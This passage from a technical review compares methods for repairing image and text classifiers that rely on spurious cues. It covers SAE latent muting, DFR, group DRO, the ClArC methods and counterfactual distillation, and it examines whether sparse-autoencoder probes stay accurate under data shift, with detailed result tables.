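The baselines also look weak. DFR reached 92.9% on Waterbirds in the original study by Kirichenko and colleagues, with around 1,200 validation images available, but 83.4% here with 800. Group subsampling scored 89.1% in earlier work with at most 56 images per group, but 61.6% here with 50. Different test images and training details may explain part of these gaps. Still, a better-tuned baseline could well have removed muting's lead on Waterbirds. Better tuning seems less likely to close the 54-point gap on ISIC with ResNet-50.

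The study doesn't report how well muting works without an SAE. The same labels could be used to compute a difference-of-means direction and remove it from the original activations, which would also keep the trained last layer. If this worked as well as muting SAE features, the advantage over DFR would come from keeping that layer rather than from the SAE.

### Which results can be compared?

The next table gives the main results, with average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second. Rows with the same letter use the same starting network and test data, so only those can be compared directly, even if the backbone in another row has the same name. Rows marked F are the results Jo and colleagues report for the standard methods. Rows marked G come from *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026), which trained classifiers on DINOv2, a large network that learned from images without labels or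 captions.

| Set | Method | Backbone | Labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No repair | CLIP ViT-B/32 | None | 68.8 / 22.4 | – |
| A | SAE ablation, relaxed | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Cue on training data, groups on validation data | 70.1 / 36.6 | – |
| B | No repair | CLIP ViT-B/32 | None | 68.5 / 41.4 | 84.3 / 78.9 |
| B | DIAL (SAE) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | None, but cue named in words | 71.9 / 52.8 | 85.5 / 83.5 |
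| B | TIE | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Cue | 79.8 / 71.4 | 85.1 / 82.6 |
| C | No repair | CLIP ViT-L/14 | None | 83.7 / 31.9 | 81.2 / 73.4 |
| C | DIAL (SAE) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | None, but cue named in words | 82.6 / 68.7 | 86.9 / 85.2 |
| C | TIE | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Cue | 84.1 / 78.8 | 86.2 / 84.6 |
| D | No repair | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Class | 82.7 / 67.9 | – |
| D | DFR | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Class, plus 25 images per group | 88.1 / 78.4 | – |
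| D | Muting (SAE) | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Class, plus 25 images per group | 90.8 / 83.3 | – |
| E | No repair | Fine-tuned AlexNet | Class | 66.8 / 20.2 | – |
| E | DFR | Fine-tuned AlexNet | Class, plus 25 images per group | 68.7 / 58.4 | – |
| E | Muting (SAE) | Fine-tuned AlexNet | Class, plus 25 images per group | 70.5 / 41.2 | – |
| F | Group DRO | Fine-tuned network | Groups on training and validation data | 92.7 / 90.6 | 92.6 / 89.3 |
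| F | JTT | Fine-tuned network | Class, plus groups on validation data | 89.3 / 83.8 | 88.1 / 81.5 |
| F | DFR on training data | Fine-tuned network | Groups on training and validation data | 97.0 / 90.2 | 90.6 / 80.7 |
| G | Linear probe | DINOv2 ViT-G | Class | 97.8 / 92.8 | – |
| G | DFR | DINOv2 ViT-G | Class, plus groups | 98.1 / 96.4 | – |

Sets A and B both start from zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32, but their worst-group scores on Waterbirds before any repair are 22.4% and 41.4%. This 19-point gap is larger than the gain from either SAE repair, so the same backbone name isn't enough to make their results comparable. Different wording of the two class texts or different pretrained weights could explain the gap.

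On CelebA, DIAL scores higher than JTT (85.2% in set C against 81.5% in set F) and uses no labelled images, but it started from a stronger model. Zero-shot CLIP already scores 73% to 79% without a repair, whereas Jo and colleagues got only 47.7% from ordinary training. DIAL raised CLIP's score by 12 points, while JTT raised its network's score by 34. CLIP was never trained on CelebA's skewed groups, so there was less to correct.

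A better backbone can matter more than any of these repairs. In experiments by Rammohan and colleagues, a linear probe on the largest DINOv2 model reached 92.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without group labels or any repair, higher than every SAE result in the table. The same probe on the smallest DINOv2 model reached 72.7%.

Only sets D and E compare an SAE repair with a group-label method under equal conditions. The SAE repair performs better in set D when labels are scarce, but worse in set E. Neither set includes group DRO or JTT. Vitry and colleagues report scores for group DRO, JTT and DFR next to their own, but their repair doesn't use an SAE. They also copied those scores from experiments on ResNet-50, while their own Waterbirds experiments used a smaller network.

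### Repair without retraining

Three of these repairs leave the classifier's weights unchanged, which their developers present as an advantage when retraining is impractical. DIAL gives the best indication of how much accuracy can improve without retraining. Across five CLIP-style backbones, it raised worst-group accuracy by 5 to 37 points on Waterbirds and by 2 to 12 points on CelebA.

Other methods achieve similar gains without an SAE. Rammohan and colleagues crop each picture around the area where a small network's attention is strongest, then classify the crop with zero-shot CLIP. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 46.9% to 64.5% without anyone having to name the cue. Cropping works on Waterbirds because the cue is in the background behind the bird. It wouldn't help much on CelebA, where hair colour and gender appear in the same part of the picture.

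Simpler ways of splitting up CLIP's representations can also work. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) divides the image vectors into just 50 concepts, and removing the background ones improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) also reports a clear improvement from removing background directions, which it finds in CLIP's weights without using any images.

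A lack of suitable labels is a more serious obstacle to retraining than a lack of access to the network, which rarely rules it out in practice. Anyone who can insert an SAE before the last layer can usually replace that layer too, and fitting a new one takes little computation.

In one test, Ahsan and colleagues labelled only waterbirds, 25 on land and 25 on water. DFR can't learn to tell waterbirds from landbirds using pictures of waterbirds alone, but muting only requires identifying the latents that respond to the background. Muting with these 50 images raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 81.8%, close to the 83.3% it reached with labelled images from all four groups.

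## Which repairs work when few examples break the correlation?

When each group had only 25 labelled images, muting SAE latents beat deep feature reweighting (DFR) in three of four tests. Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five repairs in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, where most of the training sets contain only eight images from each minority group. They applied all five to the same biased classifiers, so the scores are directly comparable. None of the repairs uses an SAE. Two edit or penalise a direction in the network's activations, and the other three change the training data or its weighting.

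### The datasets

| Dataset | Intended label | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial) | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or healthy tissue | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Primordial or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

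All the datasets except Follicles have 800 training images and 200 validation images, and come in two versions. In the symmetric version of Squares, 98% of the dark squares have a bright background and 98% of the bright squares have a dark one. This leaves two minority groups, each with eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, the dark squares are split evenly between the two backgrounds, but only 2% of the bright squares have a dark background, which leaves one minority group of the same size. Follicles keeps its natural correlation, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

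Delzer and Bender trained a small image network (ResNet-18) on each version, starting from random weights. Seven of the nine networks fitted every training image, including those in the minority groups. On test images, their worst-group accuracy ranged from 1.0% to 48.1%.

The study's main measure is average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. A classifier that uses only the cue would score 50% on the symmetric versions, because it gets two groups right and two wrong.

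### A direction for the cue

Both feature-level methods start from a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the activations that represents a labelled concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced CAVs. A CAV is usually the weight vector of a linear probe that separates examples with the concept from those without it.

These weights can be a poor guide to how the cue changes the activations. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a watermark adds W to the first, and the lighting adds the same random amount n to both:

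*a* = (W + n, n)

Subtracting the second number from the first gives W exactly, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). But adding a watermark moves the activation along (1, 0). If we project out the probe's direction, both numbers become W/2 + n, so both still depend on the watermark.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) attributes the problem to "distractor" signals, like the lighting here, and proposes a pattern-based CAV instead:

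*v* = covariance of *a* and *q* ÷ variance of *q*

Here *q* is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent, so the formula gives the average activation with the cue minus the average without it. This is the difference-of-means direction used in concept erasure. In the example, this direction is a multiple of (1, 0) as long as the lighting is unrelated to the watermark.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues tested this in *From Hope to Safety* (2023) by adding artificial cues to images and measuring how the activations moved. In one network, the pattern-based concept activation vector (CAV) had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average movement, compared with less than 0.6 for probe weights.

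Delzer and Bender calculate the CAV from images of a single class, because otherwise it would also contain the intended signal. In the symmetric versions, each class has only eight training images with one of the two cue values. In the asymmetric versions, one class has 200 training images with each cue value, so the CAV can be much more precise. DFR can't benefit from these extra images, because it needs equal numbers from all four groups and the smallest group still has only eight.

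### Projecting out the direction

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced projective class artifact compensation, or P-ClArC. It replaces each activation vector *a* with

*a′ = a − [v·(a − z)] v*

where *v* is the CAV scaled to length one and *z* is the average activation of examples without the cue. If images with a watermark typically measure 5 along *v* and clean images measure 1, every image measures 1 afterwards.

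P-ClArC sets the value along the cue's direction to one typical of clean images, whereas INLP's projection would set it to 0. With a typical value, the old classifier's threshold may still fit, so P-ClArC needs no retraining in its original setting, where the cue occurs in only one class. Delzer and Bender did fine-tune the layers after the projection, but they froze the earlier layers, which could otherwise have learned to represent the cue in another direction.

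P-ClArC assumes that everything else the network needs is perpendicular to *v*. When this is false, accuracy can fall sharply. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' tests on skin photographs, projection without retraining reduced accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 19.7%.

### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

Dreyer and colleagues proposed RR-ClArC (right-reason ClArC) as an alternative. It leaves the activations alone and trains the later layers to ignore the direction, by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

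penalty = λ × (*v* · ∇s(*a*))²

s(*a*) is the classifier's output as a function of the activations, and ∇s(*a*) is its gradient. The dot product ∇s(*a*)·*v* measures how fast the output changes along the cue direction. If the output rises by 3 per unit along that direction, the penalty is 9λ. For a linear head with weights *w*, the term in brackets is *w·v*, so training pushes *w* towards being perpendicular to the CAV.

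The penalty can also apply to a single class. In a test with artificial timestamps on photographs of tench, a fish, RR-ClArC trained the network to ignore timestamps for "tench" without harming classes such as "digital clock". P-ClArC removed the direction for every class, and accuracy on the clock-like classes fell.

RR-ClArC had the highest or joint highest accuracy on images with the cue in all 12 combinations of three networks and four datasets. But Dreyer and colleagues compared it only with other explanation-based methods, not with group DRO or DFR.

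### Generating images that flip the decision

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) comes from Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. They were examining a follicle classifier whose heat maps did not reveal what it relied on. When they generated small edits that flipped its decision, many edits changed the follicle's size, which a heat map can't easily show. CFKD uses such edits as training data. In Delzer and Bender's version, it has five steps:

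1. Train an image generator on the same biased images as the classifier.
2. For each training and validation image, generate four edited versions, each meant to flip the classifier's decision with a small change.
3. Ask a teacher whether each edited image really belongs to the new class.
4. If it doesn't, add it to the data with its original label. Discard the others.
5. Retrain the classifier's last layer on the enlarged dataset.

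Suppose the classifier changes its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" when the generator makes the watermark more opaque. The teacher still labels the person "not smiling", so the edited picture becomes a new example of a minority group. The teacher has to recognise a smile, but nobody has to know that the watermark is the cue.

CFKD is a form of counterfactual augmentation in which the classifier's mistakes determine the edits. Training stops based on "feedback accuracy", the share of decision-flipping edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class.

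The teacher could be a person, but Delzer and Bender used an oracle, a second network trained on data with equal groups. This gives CFKD indirect access to information that the other methods don't have.

### Results with true group labels

The other four methods need labels for the cue. The table shows their average group accuracy followed by their worst-group accuracy, in per cent, when they use the true labels. The last row is the unweighted average of the nine rows above it.

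| Dataset | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
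| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
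| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Average | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the three explanation-based methods (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally outperform the other two, and that CFKD is the most consistent. It has the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. It clearly failed only on the asymmetric Camelyon17, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. They couldn't find the reason, partly because judging edited tissue images takes medical expertise.

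The ranking is less clear by worst-group accuracy. P-ClArC is four points ahead of group DRO on average group accuracy but half a point behind on the worst group. Without the two artificial Squares datasets, RR-ClArC beats CFKD on the worst group, with an average of 58.6% against 57.8%. The researchers chose settings by average group accuracy, so tuning for worst-group accuracy might have changed these scores.

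Group DRO beats DFR on worst-group accuracy in seven of nine cases, but on average group accuracy in only five. The Follicles results can't separate the methods on the worst group, because the scores are consistent with groups of 24 to 27 test images, where one image changes accuracy by about four points.

The fairest test of feature-level repair here compares RR-ClArC with group DRO and DFR, because all three use the same images and labels. RR-ClArC has higher average group accuracy than the other two on seven of the nine datasets. This agrees with the muting results, and the reason may be the same. Estimating one direction takes fewer images than adjusting weights for all 512 of ResNet-18's final activations, as DFR does.

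### Were DFR and group DRO at their best?

Delzer and Bender used neither method in its usual form. For DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer from scratch on data that the network hadn't trained on. Delzer and Bender had no images to hold out, so they fine-tuned the existing last layer on a balanced subset of the original training images. On most datasets this subset had only 32 images. The network already classified nearly all of them correctly, with a loss close to zero, so the layer had little to learn from them.

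DFR did much better on Follicles, where it had 372 images, on which the network's initial accuracy was only 81.6%. It ranked second there by average group accuracy and first by worst-group accuracy.

In Delzer and Bender's experiments, CFKD and DFR both retrained only the last layer of the same network, but CFKD reached 94.5% on the symmetric Squares and DFR only 52.1%. The network's existing features were evidently good enough. DFR lacked suitable examples to train on, or a loss large enough to change the weights. These results count against what Delzer and Bender also suggest, that retraining only the last layer may not be enough for simple cues such as background brightness, which earlier layers may separate better.

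Group DRO had a similar problem. It normally trains a network from scratch, but here it started from networks that had already memorised most of the training set, and in that condition it loses its advantage over ordinary training. Delzer and Bender used strong regularisation during the repair, which may have undone some of the memorisation over several hundred passes through the data. Starting every method from the same network makes the methods easier to compare, but someone using group DRO would have no reason to start from a network that had memorised its training data.

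The networks also had no pretraining, which makes the task harder for every method and probably for DFR in particular. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the Camelyon17 test with UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images. With a linear classifier on UNI's features, average group accuracy was 70.6% before repair, 73.6% with DFR and 75.2% with CFKD. In the same paper, the gap between the two repairs was almost seven points with the ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

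### Choosing settings with two validation images

In this study, the validation data are as skewed as the training data. With two validation images in a minority group, misclassifying one lowers that group's accuracy by 50 points and average group accuracy by 12.5 points.

In a symmetric dataset, a repair with 50% accuracy on each minority group has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four minority validation images correctly. If a researcher tries 160 settings with this accuracy and their errors are independent, about ten will classify all four correctly by luck. A repair with 80% accuracy on each minority group does so only 41% of the time, so the researcher may select a worse repair that got lucky. This becomes more likely as the researcher tries more settings.

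This mattered most for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings. Both require choosing a layer for the CAV and a method for computing it, and RR-ClArC also has a penalty strength λ, which ranged from 0.1 to 10 million. On the asymmetric Blond dataset, P-ClArC did best on validation images when it projected after the first layer, but best on test images when it projected after the sixth. Even on Follicles, where the minority groups have more than two validation images each, the chosen version of P-ClArC scored 76.6%, while the same settings with a pattern-based CAV would have scored 81.1%.

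For group DRO, the researchers tuned only the strength of the penalty on large weights, choosing from five values. They think this smaller search reduced the risk of picking a setting that scored well by chance and made group DRO's gains more consistent.

CFKD largely avoids the problem because the teacher judges four edits of every validation image, and most of those images come from the large groups. Its selection is more reliable partly because the teacher provides extra information. An oracle could also have labelled newly generated validation images for the other methods.

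### Inferring the labels from heat maps

Real datasets rarely come with cue labels. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiment with labels inferred by spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a semi-automated method from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). It groups images by what the classifier seems to use:

1. Make a heat map for each image by passing the classifier's output backwards through the layers. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to a neuron with a share of 6, they receive 4 and 2.
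2. Measure how similar each pair of heat maps is.
3. Use these similarities to place the images on a map, with similar ones close together.
4. Find clusters on the map and decide which ones reflect the cue.

The heat maps can also come from inner layers, which helps when the cue and the intended signal overlap in the picture.

SpRAy worked well on Squares, but gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. On the symmetric Smiling dataset, only six of the 30 images it placed in one minority group belonged there. On Blond, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, the most obvious cluster was a few images with a black bar across them, instead of images with the same colour cast. The background colour and the black bar may both have been real spurious cues in such small samples, so SpRAy could still help discover cues that nobody expected.

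Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers mostly drew the clusters by hand. They knew the cue and could check their clusters against the true labels. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same clusters.

The next table shows average group accuracy, first with true labels and then with inferred labels, for the five datasets where SpRAy worked. CFKD's scores don't change because it doesn't use these labels.

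| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

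On average, inferred labels lowered the scores of DFR, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC by three to four points each, and that of group DRO by less than one point. RR-ClArC varied most, and on Follicles it scored below the unrepaired network's 72.5%.

On the Smiling dataset, the inferred labels hurt RR-ClArC mainly through model selection, because mislabelled validation images caused a worse version to be chosen over a good one. The version with the twelfth-best validation score did about as well on the test set as the best version with true labels.

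The Squares rows also show roughly how noisy the results are. Their inferred labels are almost identical to the true ones, yet P-ClArC lost nine points on one version and RR-ClArC gained seven on the other. The study trained only one starting network per dataset, so a difference of several points on a single dataset may be chance. RR-ClArC's lead over group DRO is more convincing because it appears on most of the datasets.

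### Where does CFKD's lead come from?

The two people who wrote the 2026 comparison also worked on the 2025 CFKD paper, and one of them, Sidney Bender, developed CFKD. The 2025 paper already contained the same scores for CFKD, group DRO and P-ClArC on Follicles and the four symmetric datasets. The 2026 study adds the asymmetric datasets and the inferred labels, but it isn't an independent replication. DFR's scores, however, changed between the two papers, from 73.3% to 82.7% on Follicles and from 71.9% to 63.2% on the symmetric Camelyon17, so its results evidently depend a good deal on details of the setup.

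In the 2025 paper's control experiments, adding images from the same type of generator, without using the classifier's mistakes to choose the edits, raised average group accuracy by 12 points on Smiling, by four on Squares, and not at all on the other three datasets. A teacher that answered at random reduced a Squares classifier to chance accuracy. The gain therefore depends on the choice of edits and on the teacher's answers, and more data alone wouldn't produce it. A human teacher also improved the Squares classifier, though less than the oracle did, in a test with a weaker correlation and a task that takes no expertise.

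CFKD, like the generated edits that Alavi tested, needs a good image editor. Bender and colleagues tried three alternatives to its editing method in 2025. None improved the Camelyon17 classifier, and two made it worse. One alternative, ACE, did almost as well as the original on Smiling but had no effect on Squares.

The main reason for caution about CFKD's lead is that its oracle was trained on data with equal groups, which the other methods lacked. In their 2023 paper, Bender and colleagues themselves called an oracle unsuitable for real use, because anyone with such data should train the classifier on it directly. The results tables don't include the oracle's accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the oracle's advantage CFKD passed on.

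A human teacher would have to make about 4,000 judgements for a dataset of 1,000 images. Labelling the cue in every image would take only 1,000, but it would require knowing the cue and wouldn't create new minority examples.

CFKD repairs the classifier by adding data, so its lead is not evidence for editing internal features, even though Delzer and Bender group it with P-ClArC and RR-ClArC as an explanation-based method. A method that changes the data has the highest average group accuracy on seven of the nine datasets, and RR-ClArC has the highest on the other two.

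CFKD can work even when the correlation is perfect, because it generates examples for the empty groups. Bender and colleagues found in 2025 that it remained effective on Squares and Smiling under a perfect correlation. The ClArC methods fail in this case, as do DFR and group DRO, because they need at least one class that contains both cue values. SHIFT was designed for the same situation, but it relies on a person to judge internal features, while CFKD relies on a teacher to judge pictures.

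## Do sparse-autoencoder features beat ordinary probes when the data shift?

SHIFT can remove a cue cleanly only if the SAE represents the cue and the intended signal with different latents. If SAEs usually do this, they should also help with the simpler task of training a probe that stays accurate when the data shift, meaning that the test inputs differ systematically from the training inputs. An ordinary linear probe can use any direction that predicts the label in the training data, including directions that carry cues. A sparse probe uses only a few latents, so it is less able to rely on cues, and it should stay more accurate under shift if those latents represent the intended signal.

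Several research groups have tested this prediction on language models. In most of their tests, ordinary probes did as well or better.

### 113 datasets and five conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each text, they took Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activations on the last token.

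Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. Five competing methods used the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The metric was ROC-AUC (AUC), where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

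The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the five ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUC, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with SAE probes included, and compared the test AUC of the two picks. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Adding the SAE probe would then lower the test AUC by 0.02, because it would be picked for its higher validation score despite doing worse on the test data.

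| Condition | What varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly lower average AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Covariate shift | Language or type of input in the test set | Often worse |

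In the last two rows, the validation data are a poor guide to the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. How they chose between methods doesn't explain the negative results elsewhere, because SAE probes also trailed logistic regression in direct comparisons. The results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers tested every condition except covariate shift.

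Covariate shift is the most relevant condition here, but it covers only eight tasks with 300 test examples each. Some tasks use translated texts, and others use texts with altered names or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. None reverses a known spurious cue, as the minority groups in Waterbirds do.

Anthropic earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activation in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that use only the last token. When they added a baseline that learns which tokens to focus on, the highest-activation probes won on only 8.7%. These percentages match nine, one and four wins out of 46 datasets, so the results differ by only a few datasets, although the paper mentions 60.

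### A latent that works only in English

To find out why SAE probes did badly under covariate shift, Kantamneni and colleagues looked at individual latents. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the shifted test set contained French translations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the eight latents that best separated the training examples. OpenAI's o1, which was told to put spurious latents last, then ranked the descriptions by relevance. The table lists the latents in o1's order.

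| Latent's description, shortened | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor locations and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Parts of a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Places, attractions and travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Technical terms and components | 0.92 | 0.45 |
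| Laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The first latent didn't respond at all to the French phrase for "living room", although it looks like an ideal detector for the task. When the researchers tried 15 other languages, it was always less active than in English. Its description was accurate for English text but didn't mention this limit. The laboratory latent, which o1 ranked last, did slightly better in French, though with 300 examples the difference could be noise.

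The researchers also tried dropping the latents that o1 considered least relevant, which resembles the human step in SHIFT. AUC on the shifted data rose by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on a task about whether a sentence answers a question. Pruning failed on a third task, recognising politicians, which seems to need all eight latents. Both gains were small compared with the loss from the shift, so cue latents can't have been the main problem. The latents that seemed relevant didn't generalise either.

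### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a single task in more depth in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025). Their probes had to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful.

The probes' training set had 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless requests included harmful-looking text, for example by asking how many words it contains. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

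A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and were almost perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but were distinctly worse than the linear probe on the shifted data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of that gap.

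The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which leaves out the error term. Using the reconstruction lowered AUC by only 0.002 on ordinary test data but by 0.048 on the shifted data. The SAE evidently discarded information that hardly mattered until the prompts changed.

### Why might the latents fall short?

Smith and colleagues give four possible explanations and suspect that several apply:

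- Harmful intent may not break down into a few of the concepts that the model uses.
- It may break down that way, but the SAE's latents may represent those concepts imprecisely.
- The SAE may have no latents for some of the necessary concepts.
- The SAE may represent cues as cleanly as the intended signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

The last explanation would favor SHIFT most, because a person could then remove the cue latents. But Smith and colleagues had already removed the formatting cues they found in their training data, and the sparse probes still did worse than ordinary probes.

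Other studies suggest that the SAEs themselves are part of the problem. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts in generated texts. Simple methods such as difference of means and logistic regression did better than SAEs, even though the concepts came from descriptions of SAE latents, which should have favoured SAEs. The test involved no deliberate data shift, so it shows a general weakness in how SAEs detect concepts.

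Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found that the usual selection method can miss suitable latents. They looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable, using 2,000 examples from a reading-comprehension dataset. On similar questions, the best single latents reached about 80% accuracy and linear probes about 90%. On other kinds of questions, the accuracy of both varied widely. Some latents matched the linear probe on one dataset, and the linear probe did badly on questions about celebrities.

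At an earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found latents that worked well for celebrities and for equations, but training on reading comprehension had selected different ones. Combining more latents improved accuracy on reading comprehension but did not beat the best single latent on the other two tasks. Finding the right latents may therefore require labelled examples from the new setting, which would also help an ordinary probe.

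### When a sparse method should win

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) that the original idea is sound but current SAEs carry it out badly. They start from the fact that a model can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions and represent three concepts, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). In training, A and C each appear with B but never with each other. The first coordinate is positive whenever A is present and negative whenever C is present, so a linear probe for A can classify every training example correctly using that coordinate.

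If A appears at strength 1 and C at strength 2, the activation is (1, 0) + 2 × (−1, −1) = (−1, −2), and the probe wrongly classifies A as absent. A method given the three directions can still find the right answer by assuming that at most two concepts are present, each with a positive strength, because no other such combination gives (−1, −2).

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with 50 to 10,000 concepts, withholding some combinations of concepts from training. A method that searches for the best sparse combination of directions for each input reached about 97% accuracy on the withheld combinations when it was given the true directions. When it had to learn the directions itself, its accuracy with up to 500 concepts was 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but with more concepts it was less accurate than the probe. Probes on sparse-autoencoder latents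 had no consistent advantage over probes on raw activations at any number of concepts.

The SAE's directions seem to be the main cause, because keeping them but replacing the SAE's encoder with the slower search hardly improved the results.

This experiment comes closest to a spurious-cue test, because B is a cue for A in the training data and then disappears. But the researchers had no dataset of real text with withheld combinations. On eight ordinary text tasks with Gemma-2-2B, their method averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for raw activations and 94.6% for SAE latents.

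### A case where SAE probes generalised better

The main result in favour of SAE probes comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the probes only on artificial messages and tested them on real ones.

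On the real messages, SAE probes found more of the personal information than probes on raw activations, including those that learn which tokens to focus on. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. A small language model fine-tuned for the task matched them on a strict measure of recall and beat them on a looser one.

Goodfire suggests several reasons its result differs from earlier ones. Its shift from artificial to real messages may be larger, its SAE has fewer latents relative to the model's dimensions, its probe classifies single tokens, and much of its text is Japanese. SAE probes didn't beat ordinary ones on English text alone, though that comparison used artificial messages.

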